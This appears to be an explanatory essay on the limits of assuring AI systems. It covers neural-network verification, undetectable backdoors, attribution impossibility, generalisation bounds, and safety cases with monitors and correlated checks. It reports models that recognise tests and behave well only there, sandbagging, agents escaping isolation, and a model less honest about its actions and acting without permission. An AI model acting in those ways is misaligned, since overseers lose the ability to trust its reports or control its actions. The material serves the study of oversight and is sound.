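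A proof does not have to check every case individually. For example, it is possible to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding every pair. The practical difficulty is finding a similar shortcut for a network.

### Why the search for a proof can take so long

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. It asks whether any input that satisfies one set of linear constraints produces an output that satisfies another. For a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, the input constraints might describe a nearby aircraft on a collision course, and the output constraints might describe the advice "clear of conflict". If no such input exists, the network never gives that advice in that situation.

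This problem is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. Such a method would also solve many other problems in polynomial time, including many for which no polynomial-time method is known. Most theorists believe no such method exists.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle requires at least one of $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU is enough to compute

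$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b - c),$$

which is 1 if the requirement is met and 0 if it isn't. For a puzzle with $n$ such requirements, the network adds up the $n$ results. Asking whether the total can reach $n$ is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof, partly to do with inputs between 0 and 1, and repaired them. They also showed that the problem stays just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

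NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes which of the two each ReLU does, the whole network is linear and the property is easy to check. With 300 ReLUs there are $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$, but a good search can discard most of them in large groups. Katz and colleagues used such a search on 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. They proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. For another property, the search found an input on which a network gave the wrong advice.

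The time a proof took depended heavily on how much it had to cover. For one input, proving that the advice stayed the same took six seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

### What verifiers can handle now

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This 94 per cent success rate doesn't carry over to networks in general, because the participants proposed many of the problems and voted on which to include in the main track.

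The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. One set of problems used transformers that classify small images and have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The task was to determine whether changing each colour value by at most 1/255 could alter the label. Transformers are harder to verify because they contain operations besides ReLUs, such as the softmax in attention.

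In one set of problems, a model converted sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters sorted the lists into two classes, such as whether or not the user was asking if they were talking to a robot. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists. The verifier then had to prove that the network gave every point in the box the same, correct label. This is stronger than testing the rewordings one by one, but a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the small network, not the much larger model that produced the numbers.

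Even a successful proof depends on some assumptions. Many verification methods treat the network as computing with exact real numbers, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a counterexample very close to a boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. Verifiers also have bugs. In the competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, the winner gave one, and the second-placed tool, which its makers wrote mostly with Claude over two months, gave none. A longer-term aim of the competition is to require proofs that another program can check, so that users needn't trust the verifier.

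### Specifying "for good reasons"

To prove that a language model reaches its conclusions for good reasons, someone would first have to state that as a formal property, so faster verifiers alone would not be enough. Each of the competition's problems defines a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. "The aircraft is within a certain distance" is easy to express this way, but nobody has a formula for the set of fair questions or the set of sound answers.

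The phrase also refers to how the model gets from one to the other. Two networks that give the same output for every input satisfy the same input-output properties, even if one compares the lengths of rivers and the other uses their reputations. To distinguish them, a specification would have to mention the activations, and it would need a correct interpretation of them, which researchers don't have.

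A more modest property compares two runs of a network. A developer might require that adding "My teacher favours the Elbe" never changes the answer to a question about rivers, which extends the cue test to all inputs. The competition's older specification format could not express properties that apply the same network more than once, but the version released in 2026 can. Katz and colleagues had already tried comparing two copies of a network across all inputs, but succeeded only with small networks because the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs.

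Even here the requirement needs exceptions. If the teacher is a hydrologist with new measurements, ignoring her would be a mistake. The specification would have to define when an opinion counts as evidence, which is much of what people mean by good reasons.

### Behaviour that a malicious trainer hides

A bank that has someone else train its loan model might want to prove that the model contains no backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can be impossible. A backdoor in this paper lets anyone with a secret key control the model's decision by changing an input very slightly. The bank's accuracy tests would not reveal it, because inputs that trigger it almost never occur in ordinary data.

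They prove two results, which apply to different situations:

- A malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test can find even one input on which it differs from the original, if the tester can only submit inputs and see outputs. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- For certain training methods, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone with all the parameters and the training data. The proof covers two simple kinds of model based on random features and assumes that certain mathematical problems, which cryptographers and theorists widely believe to be hard, really are.

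"Efficient" means running in polynomial time, so a search with no time limit could still succeed. But if the assumptions hold, better interpretability tools would not help with the models in the second result, because the theorem covers every efficient method, including ones not yet invented.

The second result does not cover transformers trained in the usual way, and it does not show that planted behaviours are generally undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by tampering with the training data would probably not meet their standard, because existing statistical defences can detect traces of them. Both theorems involve a trainer who deliberately builds in the concealment. A preference for one supplier that arises by accident in ordinary training may be hard to find, but the theorems give no reason to think that finding it is impossible.

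The bank may also be able to protect itself without detecting a backdoor. It could require proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure with honestly generated random numbers. This takes a lot of computation, and it doesn't help if the bank also relies on the trainer to choose the procedure. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor if the bank knows roughly how large the triggering changes are. Training the model a little further is less dependable, because the backdoors in the first result can survive it.

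### When attributions are no better than guesses

Feature attribution methods give each part of an input a number meant to represent its contribution to the output. In a loan model, income might get +0.3 and existing debt −0.2. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular. A method is complete here if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some reference inputs. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would have by itself.

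Suppose two models score applicants using only income, measured from the average and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The first model outputs $f(x) = x$, and the second outputs $f(x) = -x$. For an applicant with average income, both models output 0, which is also their average output, so completeness requires income's contribution to be 0 in both. But a higher income would increase the applicant's score under the first model and reduce it under the second.

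With more flexible models, this can happen for any applicant. The attribution depends partly on reference inputs far from the applicant, so changing the model's behaviour there can produce any attribution without affecting what happens near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who uses only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an input, for instance whether more income would help or hurt. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then in the worst case

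$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

where the two terms are the rates of correct answers when one hypothesis or the other is true. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each and so also reaches 1.

The worst case here is over all models in the class, but real training might produce only well-behaved ones. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients still performed close to chance at identifying which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data but not on images.

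The theorem doesn't cover every kind of attribution. It doesn't apply to the influence scores discussed earlier, which measure the effect of training examples rather than parts of the input. The gradient is also reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input, and most methods work on linear models. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the input many times and observing the output. Cue tests do this on a small scale, so the theorem if anything supports such experiments.

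### Guarantees about average error

Generalisation bounds are guarantees about inputs that were not in the training data. A simple version applies to a model that someone can compress to $C$ bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data. If the $n$ training examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{error on new examples} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

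Few models have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them would fit a large dataset by luck. With 100 million documents and $\delta = 0.05$, a model that compresses to a million bits has an error rate on new documents at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, the limit on that gap is nearly 20, or 2,000 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is true but useless, or "vacuous".

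Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first useful bounds for pretrained language models, with nearly a billion parameters, but they had to compress the models so drastically that they wrote poor text. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated tokens instead of documents as data points. This allowed much milder compression and extended useful bounds to LLaMA2-70B, a model that people used in practice. These results are evidence that language models learn regularities and don't just memorise their training text.

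Such a bound limits the average error, not the error on any one question. If the average is at most 6 per cent, the model could still be wrong every time on a topic that makes up 5 per cent of the data. The 95 per cent confidence refers to the random draw of the training data, not the chance that a particular conclusion is right. For these language models, "error" means error in predicting the next token, and a model can predict tokens well by repeating a common misconception.

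The guarantee also no longer holds when the inputs come from a different distribution. McCoy's 100 copies of BERT did about equally well on new examples from the usual source, as a good bound would imply, but differed widely on sentence pairs built to separate the possible rules. A bound on the first score could not have determined the second, because the training data fit more than one rule.

### Guarantees within reach

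Worst-case theorems don't rule out proofs about easier cases, and developers can create such cases on purpose. Sälzer and Lange show that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. However, the time can still grow exponentially with that limit.

Developers can also train a network so that proofs about it are easier to find. In one set of competition problems, researchers had trained image classifiers to keep the same label when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. One network classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of all test images, the label was correct and a verifier could prove that no such change would alter it. A wider network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the proven share fell to 60.3 per cent, and the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of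 images, compared with 6.6 per cent for the narrower network. Training the narrower design to withstand larger changes, of up to 8/255, reduced its accuracy to 57.2 per cent, with proofs for 35.5 per cent of images.

Restricting a language model's inputs can achieve more than any verifier. Suppose a bank gives a model loan applications that consist of twenty yes-or-no fields in a fixed template, and turns off random sampling. There are only $2^{20}$ possible prompts, about a million. At one second each, a single machine could run them all in 12 days, and the bank would know every decision the model can make on that hardware and software. It could compare the 524,288 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant is married, and check whether this field alone ever changes the outcome. The bank still wouldn't know how the model reached its decisions, and its tests would no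 longer cover every possible prompt if it added a box for comments.

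## How much assurance the evidence can support

Once the bank adds a comment box, it can no longer test the model on every possible prompt, so it has to argue from incomplete evidence that the model is safe enough to use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power set out such arguments in safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) limit each case to a given context, so a case for checking invoices gives no assurance about medical records. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

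### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim in a safety case states what the system will not do, in which use and how often. The evidence consists of test results, audits and records, and the argument explains why they support the claim. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to check suppliers' invoices and authorise payments. It might claim that of every million invoices the agent handles, fewer than one will lead to a payment that the company's records don't support. The argument could go like this:

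| Step in the argument | Evidence | Kind of evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model seldom attempts such a payment | Clean results on thousands of invoices | Testing | Unfamiliar invoices, or a model that recognises tests |
| Its training did not teach it to favour a supplier | A review of the fine-tuning data and rewards | Training | A habit that no single example displays |
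| It has no hidden preference | An audit with probes and feature dictionaries | Interpretability | A preference that these tools would miss |
| A monitor stops most attempts | The monitor's detection rate on known violations | Stated reasoning, along with actions | An attempt that needs no written plan |
| A clerk stops most of the rest | The clerk's record on planted errors | None about the model | A clerk who approves without looking |

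The monitor uses the model's stated reasoning only to look for plans to overpay, and the clerk's check doesn't depend on knowing why the model did anything. A company that instead approved payments because the model gave good reasons for them would need those reasons to be true and complete.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for safety into four categories: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The invoice agent must be able to make payments, so the company can't argue from inability and instead relies on control for the last two rows of the table and on trustworthiness for the rest.

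In a published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing objectives its developers didn't intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and some awareness of its own situation to do this. Tests on stand-in tasks indicated that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of the case by six outside reviewers, which took about four person-months. They found the case more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, but it did not define "severe harm", so they had to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether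 "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. More testing would not fill these gaps, because they are in the wording of the claim rather than the evidence for it.

An argument from inability also requires evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. Anthropic has considered a hypothetical model whose developers cannot rule out sandbagging.

### What a clean run of tests shows

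Suppose the company runs $n$ tests and sees no failures. If the model fails each test independently with probability $p$, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the highest failure rate at which a clean run would still have a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model used ten million times a day would fail 10,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't establish that. A developer would need 30 million clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure a day. A single failure among the $n$ tests raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. If the developer then retrains the model to fix the fault, the count strictly has to start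 again, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered systems that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, a standard used for an aircraft's most critical functions. By the formula above, showing that a system meets this standard would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

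Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They pointed out that if someone starts with no strong opinion about a system's reliability, a long period without failures gives only about even odds of another period of the same length. In terms of tests, if every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start, the chance that the next $n$ uses will also be clean is

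$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac12.$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer has even odds that the next 3,000 uses will also be free of failures. At ten million uses a day, 3,000 uses take 26 seconds. Stronger confidence has to come from other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the other evidence available to engineers was strong enough for the most demanding requirements.

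Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A large company can afford thirty million short conversations. But someone must judge whether each conversation was a failure, and a judge that catches only a share $s$ of failures raises the bound from $3/n$ to $3/(sn)$. In AISI's simulated security exercise, the monitor that read the full chain of thought missed 51 per cent of violations. If a judge missed the same share of failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures would still allow a failure rate of about 1 in 490.

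### When the tests don't resemble the use

The formula assumes that the tests are independent draws from the situations the model will meet in use. Suppose the company writes 30 basic invoices and makes 100 versions of each by changing names and amounts. If the model fails on either all versions of an invoice or none, the company has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Real models fall somewhere in between, since even a few random tokens can greatly change how harmful an answer is, as the experiments on fine-tuned models showed.

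A situation that never appears in the tests causes a worse problem. If a share $q$ of real invoices is of a kind that nobody tested, the model could fail on all of those, and the bound becomes

$$p \le (1-q)\,\frac{3}{n} + q.$$

If 3,000 tests find no failures and 1 per cent of invoices are of an untested kind, the bound is about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the original. More tests on familiar invoices would barely reduce it. This bound assumes that the model fails on every unfamiliar invoice, which is very pessimistic, but the company needs evidence about how the model generalises to justify a less pessimistic assumption.

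OpenAI encountered this problem when its employees began using a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and began monitoring the whole course of a task before it restored limited access. This was a sensible response, but the new evaluations were based on failures that had already happened. When users deliberately search for a weakness, the failure rate also depends on how hard they try.

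Evaluation awareness can make a test unrepresentative even when its content is realistic. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in them, but behaves in the rest as it would in real use. Only 600 of the 3,000 tests are then informative, so the bound rises to 1 in 200. The developer doesn't know which 600, and if the model recognised every test, a clean run would provide no bound. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is, as may have happened in Hsu and Arnesen's test.

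### Two checks that miss the same cases

The invoice company could try to reach one in a million by combining its checks. Its tests indicate that attempts occur in at most 1 in 1,000 invoices. If the monitor misses a tenth of the attempts and the clerk misses a hundredth of what gets past the monitor, the rate of undetected attempts is at most $0.001 \times 0.1 \times 0.01$, or one in a million. But the clerk's miss rate was measured on planted errors, and the attempts that fool the monitor may be the ones with the most convincing paperwork. If the clerk misses half of those, the limit rises to 50 in a million.

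The same problem arises with any two checks. If each misses 10 per cent of violations and their misses are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. If they miss the same violations, together they still miss 10 per cent. The misses can overlap even when neither check affects the other, simply because some violations are harder to detect. Let $m(x)$ be the chance that a check misses violation $x$, and suppose that it is the same for both checks. The share that both miss is then

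$$\mathbb{E}[m^2] = (\mathbb{E}[m])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(m).$$

For example, suppose 80 per cent of violations are blatant and each of two checks misses 2.5 per cent of them, while the other 20 per cent are subtle and each check misses 40 per cent of those. Each check then misses 10 per cent of all violations. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 per cent, but 3.25 per cent of violations get past both checks, and nearly all of those are subtle.

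In 1986, Knight and Leveson had people write 27 versions of the same program separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Checks on a single language model can fail together for further reasons. A model that detects a test may behave well and write nothing suspicious, so both the behavioural test and the text monitor give misleading results. A probe trained on cases that the text monitor flagged may miss the same things the monitor misses. A monitor from the same family as the model it checks may accept the same bad justifications as that model.

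A developer can measure some of this overlap by planting violations. If it plants 1,000 and each check misses 100, about 10 should escape both, assuming the misses are independent. If 40 do, the figure to use is the measured combined miss rate of 4 per cent. That rate applies to real violations only if they resemble the planted ones, and the auditing experiments give reasons to doubt that they do.

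DeepMind's argument has a similar structure, since Gemini would be safe if it lacked either stealth or situational awareness. However, both abilities tend to improve as models become more capable. The outside reviewers add that developers want some of the underlying skills because they make a product more useful. A later model could therefore lose both protections at about the same time.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its four layers of protection, which include isolated environments and monitoring, reduce its dependence on any single safeguard. It no longer relies on isolation alone, because its agents escaped in the Hugging Face incident. A block on internet access should work whatever the model's motive is, so it and a text monitor should mostly fail for different reasons. Their failures aren't fully independent, though, because a model skilled enough at hacking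 to get past the block may also be able to tamper with the monitor.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings new complexity.

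OpenAI's proposed guidelines combine technical measures with rules for making decisions. According to 卜淑情's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds for blocking a run, and keep the reasoning text hidden from automated graders. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

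In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls this a good list to aim for but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His doubt applies even to current systems, because a developer could follow every guideline without ever stating how often a given failure may occur or showing that its measures keep the rate below that limit. The dissenting report should help against wishful thinking, but the colleague who writes it works for a company that wants the run to continue. Outsiders can't easily make up for this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), no mechanism exists today to confirm with confidence that AI companies' safety claims are accurate.

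The evidence is more useful for stopping a release than for approving one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. A moderate number of bad results was enough to count against the claim that the model would stay within its instructions, but OpenAI would have needed a very large number of good results from realistic conditions to support it.

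By 30 November, OpenAI was proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would then need a way to show that their monitoring was reliable, and they would again face the problems of missed cases and shared failures.

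### What the experts expect

*Loss of Oversight*, published by AISI in May 2026, examines how the oversight of AI systems could get worse. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-governmental organisations and universities, and drew on published research and their own analysis. They found that oversight depends on properties that current systems happen to have. These systems reason in readable text, store memories and communicate in text, have only a limited ability to game evaluations, and represent information in ways that people can partly interpret.

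The report identifies more than twenty ways these properties could weaken and concludes that oversight will probably get worse unless developers intervene. Methods that might replace the current ones are not yet mature. AISI's summary adds that existing techniques mostly work well on today's systems, but some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties.

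The experts disagreed about several questions that affect how to build a safety case:

- Some expect latent reasoning to replace reasoning in text, and others don't. A case that relies on a text monitor would lose that step if it did.
- They disagree about whether monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones will be enough to prevent harm. If it is, a developer needs less evidence about the model's motives.
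- Developers set up scenarios called honeypots, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Experts disagree about how much good behaviour in a honeypot shows, partly because a model may recognise the trap.
- It is also disputed whether a model trained to be honest and to explain itself will behave that way in real use or only in training.

The 25 interviews collected arguments and experience but cannot show what will happen, so they do not settle these disagreements. The report's likelihood ratings are AISI's own judgements and cover only the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. The conclusion that current methods depend on particular properties has better support, because experiments have shown several of those properties changing.

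Jordan Taylor, the report's first author, is more optimistic about the present. He personally thinks developers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, and can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of it. He excludes traits that a model is unaware of and the hardest sandbagging models, such as those in the auditing game that AISI's blue team lost. His view therefore offers little assurance about a preference that arose by accident in training and that the model can't report.

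The report recommends that developers keep their most informative sources of evidence out of training, so that they can serve as independent checks. It also advises developers to forecast whether the properties a safety argument depends on will last, because the argument can otherwise become invalid without anyone noticing. DeepMind's reviewers found a related weakness in the company's testing schedule. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test also lacks the dangerous capability. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

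### Medicines, experts and aircraft parts

People trust many things without a full causal account of how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Patients can't check a surgeon's reasoning, and the surgeon may not be able to describe it accurately. Passengers fly on planes whose parts nobody has analysed atom by atom. If this trust is reasonable, it seems unfair to demand a complete explanation of a language model.

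Medicines are a good comparison mainly because a randomised trial can show that a drug helps without explaining how, just as a cue test can show that a hint changed an answer. Both kinds of test can also miss rare events. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. But a drug's molecule stays the same after the trial, while developers update their models every few months. A model, unlike a pill, could also behave differently because it is being tested. And drug makers need a regulator's approval based on trial data, whereas AI companies' claims get no comparable outside check.

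Human experts adapt to being watched, and their explanations can be mistaken or dishonest. People trust them anyway because of long experience with how human abilities go together. A surgeon who operates well will still know basic anatomy when a patient words a question strangely, but a language model's good performance on one set of questions is weaker evidence of how it will do on the next. Surgeons also differ in their habits and training, so they won't all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a million copies of a model might.

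DeepMind's safety case relied on the argument that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from seriously sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar stealth to do the same. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated 2 billion dollars or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over 460 million dollars. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's is well above it. Neither accident required stealth, so the harm an AI can do depends heavily on what its operators let it change.

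Physics lets engineers generalize from tests of aircraft parts. If a bracket holds under a load of ten tonnes, they have good reason to expect an identical new one to hold under eight. Developers have no similar rule for inferring from a model's good answer to a difficult question that it will answer an easier one well. Identical brackets also tend to wear out at different times, so a spare can take over when one breaks, but a spare copy of a model has the same faults as the original.

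Aircraft software is a better comparison, because every copy shares the same design errors and nobody can test it for 340,000 years. Regulators approve it anyway, largely on evidence about how engineers specified, wrote and checked it. This suggests that people can reasonably accept a system without measuring its failure rate directly. But for the most critical software, engineers must trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercised it thoroughly. A language model's developers can document how they trained it, but they can't trace its parameters to requirements in the same way.
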